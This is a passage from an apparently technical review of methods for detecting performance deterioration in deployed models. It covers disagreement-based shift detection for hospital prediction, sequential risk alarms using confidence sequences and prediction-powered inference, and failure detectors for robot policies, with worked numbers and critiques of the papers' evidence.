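Nguyen and colleagues give a lemma stating that the two conditions are equivalent if disagreement rises by at least 2(κ + ε), where ε is an error tolerance and κ is an upper limit on how much the shift can change the probability of any event. The probability that f and h disagree can therefore rise by at most κ, so no shift can meet this requirement. Rising disagreement is a reason to suspect deterioration, but it doesn't prove it.

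D3M samples alternatives because searching for the one that disagrees most would be slow. It uses a variational Bayesian last layer, which gives each class a normal distribution over scores rather than the single score an ordinary network gives. The deployed model's answer is the class with the highest average probability.

To calibrate the monitor, engineers take a batch of held-out earlier patients, without labels. For each patient, the program draws scores from the normal distributions, turns them into probabilities and uses those to draw an answer at random. It then records the share of these answers that differ from the deployed model's. The program repeats the draws and the comparison 5,000 times and keeps the highest disagreement rate. The highest rates from 1,000 such batches give the usual range. In deployment, the program repeats the procedure on the new batch and raises an alarm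 if the result reaches, for example, the 90th percentile of that range.

Detectron needs the training data in deployment because every new classifier has to fit it. In D3M, the last layer already describes which scores are plausible given the old data, and the normal range is a stored list of numbers. Privacy rules may forbid a hospital to keep the old patient records, and D3M can run without them. D3M also takes less computation to calibrate, at 0.74 quadrillion operations on tissue images compared with more than 11 quadrillion for Detectron. However, developers have to build D3M's special last layer into the model, whereas Detectron can check an existing classifier, including one made of decision trees.

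The sampling makes D3M more like a confidence monitor than its description suggests. With the default softmax, which Nguyen and colleagues used for the hospital records, the chance that a random answer differs from the deployed model's is one minus the model's confidence. Suppose the model is 95% confident about each of 200 patients. In a typical draw, 10 of the 200 answers differ from the model's, and in the most extreme of 5,000 independent draws, about 23 differ. If confidence falls to 90%, these numbers rise to 20 and about 37. D3M would detect this fall, but it could easily miss a group of patients about whom the model is confidently wrong.

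Nguyen and colleagues' own tests support this reading. When they took each draw's most likely answer instead of a random one, the highest disagreement rate was around 5% on both old and new data, so it was hardly useful for detecting a shift. With random answers, the rate was 30 to 50% on old data and often 5 to 10 points higher on shifted batches. The sampled alternatives were also not good models. On heart-disease data, the sets of answers that disagreed most matched 65% of the training labels, while the deployed model was 76% accurate on held-out patients. Nguyen and colleagues compare D3M to a miscalibrated balance scale, which can still show a difference if it errs by the same amount on both sides. They add that the sampling may widen the normal range and cause more misses.

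### What the sample-size guarantee assumes

The mathematical guarantee applies to an idealized D3M that searches perfectly through all models with a low enough error rate. Leaving out a factor that depends on the chosen rates of misses and false alarms, the number of new patients it needs grows like

(d + ln(1/β)) / (ξ − 2ε_f)²

Here d measures how flexible the acceptable models are, β is the permitted chance of a miss, ξ is the largest rise in disagreement that any acceptable model shows, and ε_f is the deployed model's error rate on old data. If ξ is 0.30 and ε_f is 0.05, the bracket is 0.20. If ε_f is 0.10, the bracket is 0.10 and the hospital needs four times as many patients. If ε_f is 0.15, the bracket is zero and the formula gives no guarantee. The heart-disease model had an error rate of 24%, so the guarantee would apply only if disagreement rose by more than 48 points, although the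 model's accuracy fell by only 11 points.

The proof also assumes two classes, independent patients and a fixed rule that determines each label from the input. Mortality doesn't follow such a rule, since two patients with identical records can have different outcomes. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee doesn't cover noisy labels.

Even the ideal version can fail, however large the batch, because it compares only the highest disagreement rates. Suppose one alternative disagrees with f on 2% of old patients and 15% of new ones, while another disagrees on 20% of old patients and 10% of new ones. The first alternative's increase is a warning sign, but the highest rate has dropped from 20% to 15%, so the monitor raises no alarm. Nguyen and colleagues prove that in such cases the detection rate is only about as high as the false-alarm rate. Such cases are less likely when the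 deployed model is more accurate, because acceptable alternatives can then disagree with it on fewer old patients.

The false-alarm guarantee is similarly limited. It covers only shifts in which no acceptable model disagrees with f more than before, so it excludes some shifts that leave f's accuracy unchanged.

### Detection rates on small batches

Both groups tested their monitors on the same three shifts, all of which lower accuracy. In the first, heart-disease models were trained on patients from Cleveland and Hungary and tested on patients from Switzerland and Long Beach. The other two shifts use Camelyon17 tissue images and CIFAR-10.1 photographs. The table shows the percentage of shifted batches that each method flagged. "Best other" is the highest result among the seven older methods that Ginsberg and colleagues tried, and it did not always come from the same method.

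| Data | Batch size | Best other | Detectron, disagreement | Detectron, entropy | D3M |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 10 | 15 | 24 | 45 | 38 |
| | 20 | 51 | 57 | 88 | 25 |
| | 50 | 98 | 82 | 100 | 69 |
| CIFAR-10.1 | 10 | 33 | 37 | 35 | 40 |
| | 20 | 52 | 54 | 56 | 45 |
| | 50 | 74 | 83 | 92 | 74 |
| Camelyon17 | 10 | 42 | 97 | 97 | 89 |
| | 20 | 62 | 100 | 100 | 93 |
| | 50 | 89 | 96 | 100 | 99 |

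Detectron's results on ten tissue images are impressive, and its entropy version beat every older method at every batch size. D3M needs larger batches. It flagged 91 to 100% of batches of 100 and at least 99% of batches of 200. Its results on small batches were erratic, and the drop in its detection rate from 38% to 25% on heart disease is probably noise, since the standard deviation between runs was 19 to 28 percentage points.

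The comparison also favours D3M. Nguyen and colleagues allowed it a false-alarm rate of 10%, but their figures for Detectron and most of the other methods are identical to those that Ginsberg and colleagues measured at 5%. They also left out Detectron's entropy version and kept only the D3M runs whose false-alarm rate on unused old data was below 10%, a check that a hospital could run on its own old data. They chose D3M's settings partly by how well it detected the shifts, which a hospital can't do for a deterioration that hasn't happened yet.

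The alarm rates are a poor guide to how much accuracy a model loses under a shift. D3M flagged 40% of ten-image batches from CIFAR-10.1, where its model lost 13 points of accuracy, but 89% from Camelyon17, where the model lost only 5. One likely reason is that hospitals stain and scan tissue differently, so the images look different even when the model classifies them correctly.

### The test on general-medicine patients

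Nguyen and colleagues used the records of more than 200,000 general-medicine patients from seven hospitals in the GEMINI database. Their model used about 900 features, including laboratory results from the first 48 hours, to predict death within 14 days. They ran D3M on batches of 200 patients, with a target false-alarm rate of 5%.

In one experiment, the model was trained on patients admitted before mid-2017 and run on each half-year from 2018 to 2021. The patients, tests and treatments changed, especially during the COVID-19 pandemic, but the model performed about as well as before. D3M rarely raised an alarm, while two older methods that compare the inputs directly gave more false alarms. This is the most encouraging result for a hospital because it comes from a real shift that was harmless.

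A monitor that rarely raises an alarm would also have passed that test, so the other experiment matters too. Nguyen and colleagues trained a model on patients aged 18 to 52, of whom 0.8% died, and tested it on batches with a growing share of patients over 85, of whom 7.8% died. Performance fell clearly, and D3M and all the other methods detected it. But the shift was extreme, and comparing the patients' average ages would have revealed it. Neither experiment shows whether D3M would detect a moderate deterioration among patients similar to those in the training data.

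D3M's practical benefit also depends on how quickly patients arrive. The database has about 18,500 patients from late 2018, or roughly 14 a day per hospital. A single hospital would need about two weeks to fill a batch of 200, and by then it would know the outcomes of the first patients. Detecting deterioration from those outcomes would still be slow, because at a death rate of 4% a batch contains only about eight deaths. D3M would save more time if the hospitals pooled their patients or if outcomes took months to appear.

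### Mistakes that cause no disagreement

Disagreement between candidate models shows where the training data doesn't determine the answer, so it can't reveal a mistake that all the candidates share. Suppose the hospital's model is linear and its training patients had normal or high potassium levels. Every linear model that fits them well will predict that risk rises with potassium. If many new patients have dangerously low potassium, all the candidates will wrongly agree that these patients are at low risk. Ginsberg and colleagues warn that Detectron may miss harmful shifts when the model class is too limited in this way.

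A more flexible model class would include models that disagree about these patients, but disagreement would also be easy to find under harmless shifts. Nguyen and colleagues note that for very flexible classes, their condition for deterioration holds under most shifts. The choice of model class affects both misses and false alarms, and developers usually choose it for accuracy rather than monitoring.

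Neither method can detect pure concept shift. If a new treatment that isn't among the model's inputs saves patients who would previously have died, the candidates disagree no more than usual, but the model predicts too many deaths. Ginsberg and colleagues limit their claims to covariate shift for this reason, and Nguyen and colleagues assume in their proofs that the labelling rule is the same before and after deployment.

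False alarms can also do harm. Ginsberg and colleagues describe a model from hospital A that Detectron clears for hospitals B and C but not for D, so patients at D may receive worse care. When they trained a model only on photographs of light-skinned celebrities, Detectron quickly raised an alarm about photographs of other people. They conclude that developers should collect more varied data rather than rely on the monitor. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that a hospital committee review D3M's alarms and decide whether to audit or retrain the model.

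## Alarms on a continuous stream, with estimated errors and a few true labels

D3M and Detectron fix their false-alarm rates for a single batch, but a hospital would keep testing new batches for years. As Merad, Martinon and Raki point out in *Industrializing Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026), at least one false alarm becomes almost certain over a long enough period. The same is true of any repeated test, including drift alarms on a language model's safety classifier.

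Podkopaev and Ramdas simulated the problem with a stream of ones and zeros whose true average was 0.6. They computed an ordinary lower confidence bound at 100 sample sizes between 20 and 1,000. Such a bound should be above the true average at most 10% of the time. It was too high in no more than 10% of runs at any single sample size, but the share of runs in which it had been too high at least once soon exceeded 10%.

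One remedy is to divide the 10% among the tests, giving half to the first, a quarter to the second and so on. The tenth test gets only about 0.01%, so it needs very strong evidence to set off the alarm. Podkopaev and Ramdas also tried a division that shrinks more slowly, but it was still much more cautious than necessary.

### A bound that is valid at all times

A confidence sequence solves the problem without dividing anything. It is a series of bounds, one for each moment, and the chance that *any* of them is wrong is at most a chosen δ.

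One way to build a confidence sequence is to imagine a gambler. Suppose the clinic learns the correct answer for every photograph and wants to know whether its classifier's error rate is above 10%. The gambler starts with £1 and bets on errors. Each wrong output multiplies the gambler's money by 2.8, and each right output multiplies it by 0.8. If the error rate is exactly 10%, the average factor is

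0.1 × 2.8 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 1

so the money doesn't grow on average. A theorem called Ville's inequality then limits the chance that it *ever* reaches £20 to 1 in 20, however long the game lasts. If the error rate is 30%, the money typically reaches £20 after about 20 photographs. The clinic can run one such game for every possible error rate, and the lower bound is the smallest rate at which the gambler has not yet reached £20.

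Podkopaev and Ramdas raise an alarm when

L_t > U₀ + ε

L_t is the lower bound on the current risk after t cases, U₀ is an upper bound on the original risk, and ε is the tolerance. The clinic's classifier was wrong on 8% of 2,000 archived photographs. Hoeffding's inequality gives a U₀ of 0.08 + √(ln 20 / 4,000), or 10.7%, with a 5% chance of being too low. If ε is three percentage points, the alarm goes off when L_t exceeds U₀ + ε, or 13.7%. If L_t also has a 5% chance of ever being too high, the chance of any false alarm is at most 10%.

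The guarantee requires independent cases and a loss with a fixed maximum, but it holds under any kind of shift. If the error rate changes over time, the gambler's game no longer works without modification, so Podkopaev and Ramdas use a different confidence sequence that bounds the running risk, the average risk since monitoring began. This average responds slowly to a late change. If the clinic's error rate is 8% for 1,000 photographs and then jumps to 20%, the running risk passes 11% only after another 333 photographs, even if the clinic knows every label. Starting a new test at every time point would detect the change sooner, but the guarantee would then cover only the average time to a false alarm.

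The rule also does not raise an alarm for harmless shifts. In one test, Podkopaev and Ramdas fed corrupted handwritten digits to a network in batches of 50, with a tolerance of ten points. Only one of the corruptions, moving the digit within the image, was consistently harmful, though it looks like the mildest to a person. They also simulated conformal test martingales, which test for any departure from the earlier data. The martingales behaved much the same whether a slow drift was harmless or harmful.

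All this needs labels. They can arrive late, and some can be missing, but the labelled cases have to be representative. The clinic's biopsies are not representative, because they come from referred patients.

### Replacing true errors with estimated ones

Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues (2024), in *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels*, replace the labels with an error estimator. They take labelled data that the deployed model hasn't trained on and measure the size of its error on each case. They train a second model on half of these cases to predict the size of the error from the input, and keep the other half for calibration. They make no corrupted copies of the data, so the estimator learns only from the model's errors on the original data.

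Putting the estimated errors directly into Podkopaev and Ramdas's rule works badly, probably because an inaccurate estimator tends to predict close to the average error for every case, so the average estimated error hardly changes when the average true error does. Amoukou and colleagues therefore use the estimates only to separate high errors from low ones.

This takes two thresholds. One defines what counts as a high true error, and the other is the estimated error above which the monitor flags a case. Amoukou and colleagues try a grid of pairs on the calibration data, discard those for which too many flags are false (the limit is 20%), and keep the pair that catches the largest share of high errors. Suppose the chosen pair gives these results on 1,000 calibration cases:

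| | High error | Low error | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 144 | 31 | 175 |
| Not flagged | 56 | 769 | 825 |
| Total | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |

The monitor catches 72% of the high errors, and 18% of its flags are false. In deployment, it can count flags without labels. Suppose the flagged share rises from 17.5% to 30%. If false flags still make up no more than 3.1% of all cases, at least 26.9% of cases now have high errors, compared with 20% before. The monitor subtracts margins for sampling error from this lower bound, using a confidence sequence for the new data, and raises an alarm if the result is still above the old level.

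The false-alarm guarantee holds only if the share of cases that are flagged but have low errors, averaged over the time since monitoring began, doesn't exceed the share in the original data. Suppose the clinic's new camera tints the photographs, which leads the estimator to flag 30% of them, while the classifier does as well as ever. At most 20% of the photographs have high errors, so at least 10% are flagged wrongly, and the monitor gives a false alarm. Amoukou and colleagues don't expect the assumption to hold exactly. In their experiments it held about half the time, and the violations were often smaller than one percentage point. However, the size of a violation can't be measured without labels.

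They also propose a more sensitive version, which compares the 26.9% with the 14.4% of cases that were both flagged and high-error in calibration. Since 3.1 + 14.4 = 17.5, this amounts to checking whether the flagged share has risen. It can therefore raise an alarm when the number of high errors is unchanged but the estimator flags more of them. The main experiments use this version because the stricter one detected far fewer shifts, and none in the house-price data.

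### What happened when the estimator met new data

Amoukou and colleagues created 7,273 shifts in four tabular datasets on house prices, bicycle hire, home-equity credit and health. They removed from the deployed model's training data most of the cases on one side of a feature's median, or all cases in one category, then gradually reintroduced them in deployment. The error estimators were poor, explaining only 10 to 26% of the variation in the errors. Even so, the monitor caught 83% of harmful shifts, and 11% of its alarms were false. A monitor that averaged the estimated errors caught 67%, and 41% of its alarms were false.

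Those two results come from different sets of shifts. Amoukou and colleagues counted a shift as harmful if the same method would have raised an alarm using the true errors. This definition gave 2,971 harmful shifts for the share of high errors and 1,218 for the average error.

The shifts were also easier for the estimator than for the deployed model. Amoukou and colleagues describe removing cases only from the training data, so the estimator could still learn from the calibration data how badly the model did on the missing groups. The same applies to their test on CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs in which models often misclassify blond men. When blond men became more common, the monitor raised the alarm almost as quickly with estimated errors as with true ones, but the estimator had already been trained on labelled examples of them.

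In a harder test, Amoukou and colleagues trained an income classifier and its error estimator on 2014 US census data from one state, then ran both on other states' data from 2014 to 2018. The monitor detected 48% of the harmful shifts, and only about 2% of its alarms were false. Averaging the estimated errors instead detected 1% of the harmful shifts. Any rise in the error rate counted as harmful, so some of the missed shifts may have been too small to matter much. Still, when the estimator was applied to unfamiliar data, the monitor failed mainly by missing harmful shifts rather than by raising false alarms.

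Amoukou and colleagues also compared their monitor with Detectron on the health data. On the largest batches, Detectron detected 98% of harmful shifts and their monitor detected 74%, but 60% of Detectron's alarms were false, compared with 4% of their monitor's. On batches of 100 cases that contained no shift, Detectron raised alarms 66% of the time (1,126 of 1,700 batches). Ginsberg and colleagues had calibrated it for 5%, so something in the setup probably upset its calibration.

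### Models that adapt during use

Some deployed models use test-time adaptation, which means they keep updating themselves on the unlabelled inputs they receive. TENT, for example, adjusts a network to make its predictions more confident. This can keep the network accurate on noisy images for longer, but it can also make it confidently wrong. In the worst case, the network collapses and gives every input the same label.

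In *Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation*, Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2025) monitor such models without a separate error estimator. They flag an output when the model's confidence falls below a threshold. Adaptation changes how often outputs at a given confidence are right, so after each update they run the model on the same 1,000 labelled images from the original data and reset the threshold to the value that best separates right outputs from wrong ones on those images.

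With 0-1 loss, the error rate is

error rate = flagged − falsely flagged + missed

where each term is a share of all cases. The monitor knows only the first term, so it subtracts the share of false flags in the original data and ignores the misses. The result is a valid lower bound if, on average since monitoring began,

falsely flagged now ≤ falsely flagged originally + missed now

Suppose the monitor flags 30% of outputs and the original share of false flags was 3%, so the bound is 27%. If 5% of outputs are now false flags and the monitor misses errors in another 4%, the true error rate is 30 − 5 + 4 = 29%, and the bound holds. Amoukou and colleagues' assumption would fail here because the share of false flags rose from 3% to 5%. Schirmer and colleagues' assumption is weaker, but checking it still requires labels from deployment.

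In tests by Schirmer and colleagues, the monitor did nearly as well as one with labels. Under the strongest noise on ImageNet photographs, it raised an alarm within 25 steps for every adaptation method in the main comparison. It raised no alarm on satellite images from later years, where the error rate rose but remained within the tolerance. When the researchers made TENT collapse by setting its learning rate too high, the monitor detected that too, although it relied on the collapsed model's confidence.

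The assumption failed throughout one test, in which the network faced the strongest noise without adapting. The monitor resets its threshold only when the model changes, so the threshold stayed the same. For methods that adapt only a network's last layer, confidence separated right from wrong predictions so poorly that the monitor missed severe shifts. Schirmer and colleagues got better results by measuring how far each image's features were from the nearest class's typical features, but an operator would need to know in advance which score suits the model.

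They also applied Amoukou and colleagues' bound to adapting models, which it was not designed for. It gave a false alarm on unshifted images for one adaptation method and missed the strongest noise for three of the five models.

### Correcting the estimates with a few labels

A few labels can remove the need for these assumptions. Zhang and colleagues call their method prediction-powered risk monitoring (PPRM). At each step, they estimate the risk from many unlabelled cases, then use a few labelled ones to measure how far off the estimates are:

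corrected risk = estimated risk on unlabelled cases + (true risk − estimated risk on labelled cases)

Suppose the estimated risk on the clinic's unlabelled photographs is 0.08. A dermatologist labels 50 others, chosen at random, and finds that the classifier was wrong on 10 of them, a risk of 0.20. The estimator had put the risk on those 50 at 0.10, so it was 0.10 too low, and the corrected risk is

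0.08 + (0.20 − 0.10) = 0.18

The correction works on average for any estimator, because the estimator is equally biased on labelled and unlabelled cases from the same source. The estimates can come from a learned monitor, or from a second model that supplies a substitute label for each case, as in Zhang and colleagues' experiments.

A poor estimator still makes the result noisier. Suppose the estimator marked exactly five of the 50 photographs as errors. If all five were real errors, the corrected risk has a standard error of about 0.042, compared with 0.057 for the 50 labels alone. If none of the five was a real error, the standard error rises to 0.076, and the clinic would have done better to ignore the estimator. (These figures leave out the small uncertainty in the 0.08.)

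Zhang and colleagues therefore multiply both estimated risks by a weight η:

corrected risk = η × 0.08 + 0.20 − η × 0.10

The best weight depends on how closely the estimated losses follow the true ones. It is about 0.89 when all five marks are right and 0 when all five are wrong. A weight of 0 leaves only the 0.20 from the labels. PPRM sets the weight from the previous 60 steps because using the current step's labels could bias the result.

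PPRM then applies Podkopaev and Ramdas's rule to the corrected risks. The false-alarm guarantee holds however bad the estimator is, provided that the labelled cases are a random sample of current data, whereas a label-free monitor can lose its guarantee when the estimator is poor. A poor estimator can still make PPRM slower to raise an alarm. When Zhang and colleagues used an inaccurate estimator, the version with an adjustable weight took about as long as a monitor using labels alone, and the version with a fixed weight could take longer. One reason is that a single corrected value can lie anywhere between −1 and 2 when η is 1, and this wider range loosens the bound.

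### How much time the estimates save

Zhang and colleagues used one labelled and 15 unlabelled cases per step in their image and language-model tests, so the number of steps equals the number of labels. They allowed a 25% chance of a false alarm, which is high for many uses. All times are approximate averages.

| Task | Risk passes the limit | Alarm with labels only | Alarm with PPRM |
|---|---|---|---|
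| Image classifier, growing noise | 600 | 800 | 760 |
| Language model, harder questions | 280 | 530 | 500 |

On the images, a much larger network supplied the substitute labels. PPRM raised the alarm 160 steps after the risk passed the limit, instead of 200, and saved 40 of 800 labels. In another test, which measured squared loss, the classifier's own predictions were the substitute labels, and the alarm came at step 760 instead of 790.

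Schirmer and colleagues' label-free monitor raised no alarm during the image test. But that test used a fixed classifier, and they designed their threshold method for models that adapt.

The deployed language model was Qwen2-VL-2B, a small model from 2024, and other language models judged its answers. The alarm came earlier when the judge was better. With the weakest judge and a fixed weight, it came at step 528, only slightly earlier than with labels alone. With GPT-4.1 and an adjustable weight, it came at step 450.

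In the telecommunications test, the monitored model was a decoder at a base station with 16 antennas. The phone occasionally sends a "pilot" symbol that the station already knows, which provides a true label without any labeling work. Each block of data had one pilot and 32 unknown symbols, and the decoder's own outputs served as substitute labels. As the direction of the signal changed and the decoder made more errors, PPRM again raised the alarm earlier on average than monitoring with the pilots alone.

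The guarantee requires labels at every step. Zhang and colleagues also tested a version with labels only at regular intervals, which was still faster than using labels alone. Between labels, this version uses Schirmer and colleagues' bound, so it again depends on their assumption.

*Extending Prediction-Powered Inference through Conformal Prediction* (2025) gets its estimates from a learned monitor in the usual sense, a model trained to predict the deployed model's errors. On forest-type data, this method also detected excessive risk much faster than the occasional labels alone did.

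Merad and colleagues have implemented PPRM in GLIDE, an open-source library. Their version's guarantee is only approximate and requires enough labels in each batch for the batch's estimate to follow a normal curve. In their safety evaluation of 568 conversations with an AI assistant, a language-model judge rated 65.5% of them as risky, while experts rated 52.5% as risky. Having the judge rate more conversations would not have removed this 13-point gap, but 100 expert labels were enough to correct it. The judge's ratings had a correlation of 0.59 with the experts', so by the usual variance formula, 100 expert labels combined with the judge's ratings give an estimate about as precise as 140 expert labels alone.

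### Choosing when to ask for labels

Labels may be too expensive to buy at every step. If the clinic labels one photograph in 100, a change just after a label goes unnoticed for the next 99. Cao (2026), in *The First-Order Value of Free Covariates in Budgeted Risk Monitoring*, proves that no rule based only on past labels can avoid this kind of wait. To a first approximation, the worst-case delay is at least

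ln A / kl(r, τ) + 1/b

Here b is the share of cases labelled in normal conditions, τ is the highest acceptable error rate and r is the new one. A sets the false-alarm limit, so that the chance of a false alarm within the first m cases is at most m/A. The term kl(r, τ) measures how easy the two error rates are to tell apart:

kl(r, τ) = r ln(r/τ) + (1 − r) ln((1 − r)/(1 − τ))

If the clinic's limit is 11%, the new rate is 20% and A is 10,000, the first part of the delay is about 270 photographs. Labelling 1% of photographs in normal times adds another 100.

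Monitoring the unlabelled inputs can remove much of the added wait. In Cao's method, a change in the inputs triggers intensive labelling, but only the labels can trigger an alarm, because an alarm based on the inputs alone could treat a fall in the error rate like a rise. For an income classifier trained on Californian data, the inputs from Washington, DC, and South Dakota differed from California's by similar amounts, yet the error rate fell from 17.1% to 14.9% in DC and rose to 27.8% in South Dakota.

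Some harmful changes don't affect the inputs, so Cao adds a second trigger based on past labels. The method may also request nearly every label after a harmless shift, because the inputs keep looking unusual. If a newspaper campaign brought the clinic many worried people with harmless moles, its dermatologists could end up labelling almost every photograph until someone reset the trigger.

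## Robot failure detectors trained on deliberately spoiled demonstrations

A robot policy is a model that turns camera images, and often a written instruction, into the robot's next movements. If the robot drops a cup it is carrying to a shelf, the policy may continue to the shelf with an empty gripper. Each movement can look reasonable while the task fails, so a monitor has to evaluate the whole attempt, or the part completed so far.

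### Why policies miss their own failures

Most policies learn by imitating demonstrations and output only their next movements, which don't indicate whether the previous ones worked. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) distinguishes erratic failures, in which the policy's planned movements keep changing, from failures in which the robot acts consistently but doesn't solve the task. *SAFE* (2025), which introduced a monitor of the same name, shows policies that miss a grasp and still try to place the object. Some policies assign probabilities to their movements, much as language models do to words. But in SAFE's simulated tests, four confidence scores based on these probabilities were little better than guessing, with average AUROCs between 0.48 and 0.62.

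Real failures are also scarce. Pacaud, Garcia and colleagues (2025), in *Guardian*, note that most robot datasets consist mainly of successes. Running a policy to collect failures takes time, can be unsafe, and requires someone to label the results. For their real-robot test, SAFE's developers recorded 30 successes and 30 failures on each of 13 tasks, for a total of 780 runs. They dropped one simulated task because the policy succeeded at it 98% of the time.

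### How AHA spoils a demonstration

Duan, Pumacay and colleagues (2024), in *AHA*, avoid this problem by spoiling successful demonstrations in the RLBench simulator. Each demonstration is a series of keyframes, the main positions the gripper passes through. Their generator, FailGen, works through the keyframes and introduces seven types of failure.

| Failure | What FailGen changes |
|---|---|
| No grasp | The gripper reaches the object but doesn't close |
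| Slip | The gripper closes, then lets go shortly afterwards |
| Wrong position | The keyframe moves sideways, up or down |
| Wrong rotation | The gripper turns to the wrong angle |
| Missing rotation | The gripper doesn't turn |
| Wrong order | The robot carries a cube to a drawer before opening it |
| Wrong object | The robot picks up the green cup instead of the red one |

The simulator's success check identifies which changes make the task fail. FailGen produced about 49,000 training examples from 79 tasks. Each example contains a grid of images, with a row for each camera and a column for each keyframe so far, and a question about whether the current step succeeded. The monitor, a vision-language model with 13 billion parameters, learns to answer "yes" or "no" and to explain each "no", for example by saying that the gripper rotated to the wrong roll angle.

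Unlike the four-step recipe, this procedure never runs the deployed model. AHA therefore isn't tied to one policy, but it is trained on errors FailGen generates rather than errors made by the policy it will monitor. The table shows how often AHA correctly classified steps as successes or failures.

| Test | AHA | GPT-4o | GPT-4o with five examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten new RLBench tasks | 70% | 50% | 61% |
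| ManiSkill, another simulator | 100% | 69% | 97% |
| RoboFail, a real robot arm | 64% | 55% | 57% |

The perfect score is weak evidence because FailGen also made the ManiSkill failures, and there were only 130 examples from four tasks. The tests also seem to contain few successes, since the model from which Duan and colleagues developed AHA scored 8%, 2% and 0%, which is what we'd expect if it nearly always answered "yes". If so, a model that always answered "no" would score close to 100%, and the scores barely measure false alarms. The RoboFail failures happened on a real arm, but Pacaud and colleagues note that people were steering it, so the failures weren't a policy's own mistakes.

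Duan and colleagues acknowledge that AHA's explanations stay close to the failures in its training data. Still, when they used the explanations to improve the reward functions for training simulated robots, the robots succeeded more often than with explanations from GPT-4o.

### Monitors trained on a policy's own runs

SAFE learns from a policy's own successes and failures. It is a probe, a small classifier that reads the policy's internal activations. At each step it takes a vector e from the policy's last layer, and one version adds up the resulting scores:

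s_t = σ(g(e₁)) + σ(g(e₂)) + … + σ(g(e_t))

Here g is a small neural network, and σ maps its output to a value between 0 and 1. The sum grows even in a successful run, so the alarm threshold changes over time. SAFE sets the threshold using successful runs, so that only a chosen share of them, such as 10%, should ever cross it.

The developers also corrected for a flaw in the simulated benchmark. Successful runs end when the robot finishes, while failed runs continue until time runs out, so a monitor could separate them perfectly just by counting seconds. To prevent this, the developers compared scores at the same time step for every run of a task.

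The next table gives AUROCs for this version of SAFE. OpenVLA and the π₀ models are policies that follow written instructions, and LIBERO and SimplerEnv are simulated benchmarks. SAFE was not trained on the "new tasks."

| Policy and setting | Familiar tasks | New tasks |
|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, LIBERO | 0.727 | 0.735 |
| π₀, LIBERO | 0.735 | 0.733 |
| π₀-FAST, LIBERO | 0.901 | 0.804 |
| π₀, SimplerEnv | 0.895 | 0.848 |
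| π₀-FAST, real robot | 0.868 | 0.642 |

SAFE carries over well to new simulated tasks but loses 23 points on the real robot. Its developers suggest that the real tasks were more varied, so their failures had less in common. In LIBERO, by contrast, π₀-FAST usually fails by moving the arm erratically until it leaves the picture. On three of the five rows, SAFE also gave more false alarms on new tasks than its threshold was supposed to allow.

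### Scoring a movement before the robot makes it

A robot's planned movement can be a mistake even when the current image looks fine, as when the robot is still holding a can but is about to release it beside the basket. *ReAP* (Liu, Qing and colleagues, 2026) presents a two-part monitor meant to catch such cases.

The first part, the detector, compresses the current camera images into a short vector and computes a risk score from it. It learns from runs labelled only as successes or failures. Every frame of a successful run has a target risk of 0, while in a failed run the target rises steadily from 0 to 1, because the early frames usually look normal. With this rising target, the first alarm came on average 45% of the way through the run, counting missed failures as 100%. When Liu and colleagues instead gave every frame of a failed run a target of 1, the average was 95%.

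The second part, the predictor, takes the vector and the policy's next ten proposed movements (one for OpenVLA) and estimates the vector that will follow them. The detector's final stage scores this predicted vector. When Liu and colleagues substituted movements from a different run of the same task, the predictor's balanced accuracy fell from 0.764 to 0.665, so its estimates depend on the proposed movements.

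ReAP raises an alarm if either score crosses its threshold. On a real two-armed robot, ReAP's balanced accuracy was 0.71 for folding cloth, 0.90 for stacking plates and 0.80 for picking up cubes, compared with 0.69, 0.89 and 0.68 for SAFE. Each task had only 40 test runs. The alarms didn't stop the robot, so the experiment doesn't show how many failures a timely stop would have prevented.

### Early warnings and false alarms

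Lowering the threshold gives earlier warnings but more false alarms. The table compares four monitors on LIBERO, with false-alarm rates calculated from Liu and colleagues' figures. FIPER checks for unusual images and uncertain actions, and Diff-DAgger measures uncertainty with the policy's training loss. The last column covers only the failures each monitor caught, in runs of 535 frames. A language model marked when each failure began, so these times are approximate.

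| Policy | Monitor | Failures caught | False alarms | Average warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | FIPER | 68% | 7% | 260 frames late |
| OpenVLA | SAFE | 49% | 12% | 27 frames late |
| OpenVLA | ReAP | 81% | 27% | 43 frames early |
| π₀ | Diff-DAgger | 99% | 93% | 64 frames early |
| π₀ | SAFE | 84% | 11% | 10 frames late |
| π₀ | ReAP | 78% | 5% | 24 frames early |

Diff-DAgger gave the earliest warnings, but it also flagged nearly every successful run. ReAP did well with π₀. With OpenVLA, it interrupted more than a quarter of successful runs, partly because either of two scores can trigger an alarm by crossing its threshold. In one OpenVLA test, ReAP caught 62 of 75 failures and flagged 21 of 75 successes. Requiring both scores to cross their thresholds would have reduced these numbers to 41 and 6. The looser rule makes sense if an alarm only prompts a person to check the robot,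 while the stricter rule makes sense if the robot abandons the task after an alarm.

Liu and colleagues combine accuracy and timing in a single score:

score = ½ × (average of 1 − t/T over failed runs + share of successful runs without an alarm)

T is the length of the run and t is the time of the first alarm. A missed failure counts as 0. The formula rewards early alarms even when a later one would have left the robot plenty of time to stop. A monitor that never raises an alarm scores 0.5, as does one that always raises it at the first frame. ReAP had the best score in all four simulated settings, including 0.701 with OpenVLA, compared with 0.622 for SAFE.

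SAFE flagged about 40% of π₀-FAST's failures on LIBERO after the first step, before anything had gone wrong. It was probably responding to a difficult task or starting position. Such a warning could still be useful if the robot can ask for help before it begins.

*VLA-FAIL* (2026) combines two signals because neither is reliable across tasks on its own. One measures how unusual the policy's internal features are, and the other checks whether successive plans agree. The first warns early but is less accurate than the second.

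### New tasks, new conditions and new policies

ReAP also loses accuracy on unfamiliar tasks. Liu and colleagues trained it on seven LIBERO tasks and tested it on the other three with OpenVLA. Its balanced accuracy fell from 0.770 in the main test to 0.677, and its combined score fell from 0.701 to 0.568, not far above the 0.5 that a monitor that does nothing would score. Even these scores relied on thresholds set using successful runs of the new tasks, which an operator might not have.

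Changes in the surroundings cause similar trouble. *SAFECAST* (Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues, 2026) adds clutter or rewords the instruction, reruns the policy, letting it make its own mistakes, and trains SAFE on the results. On a real robot running π₀, this raised SAFE's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, from 0.41 to 0.54. Flagging every run would have scored 0.73, because more than half of the runs failed. With π₀-FAST, the score rose from 0.75 to 0.81, just above the 0.77 for flagging every run.

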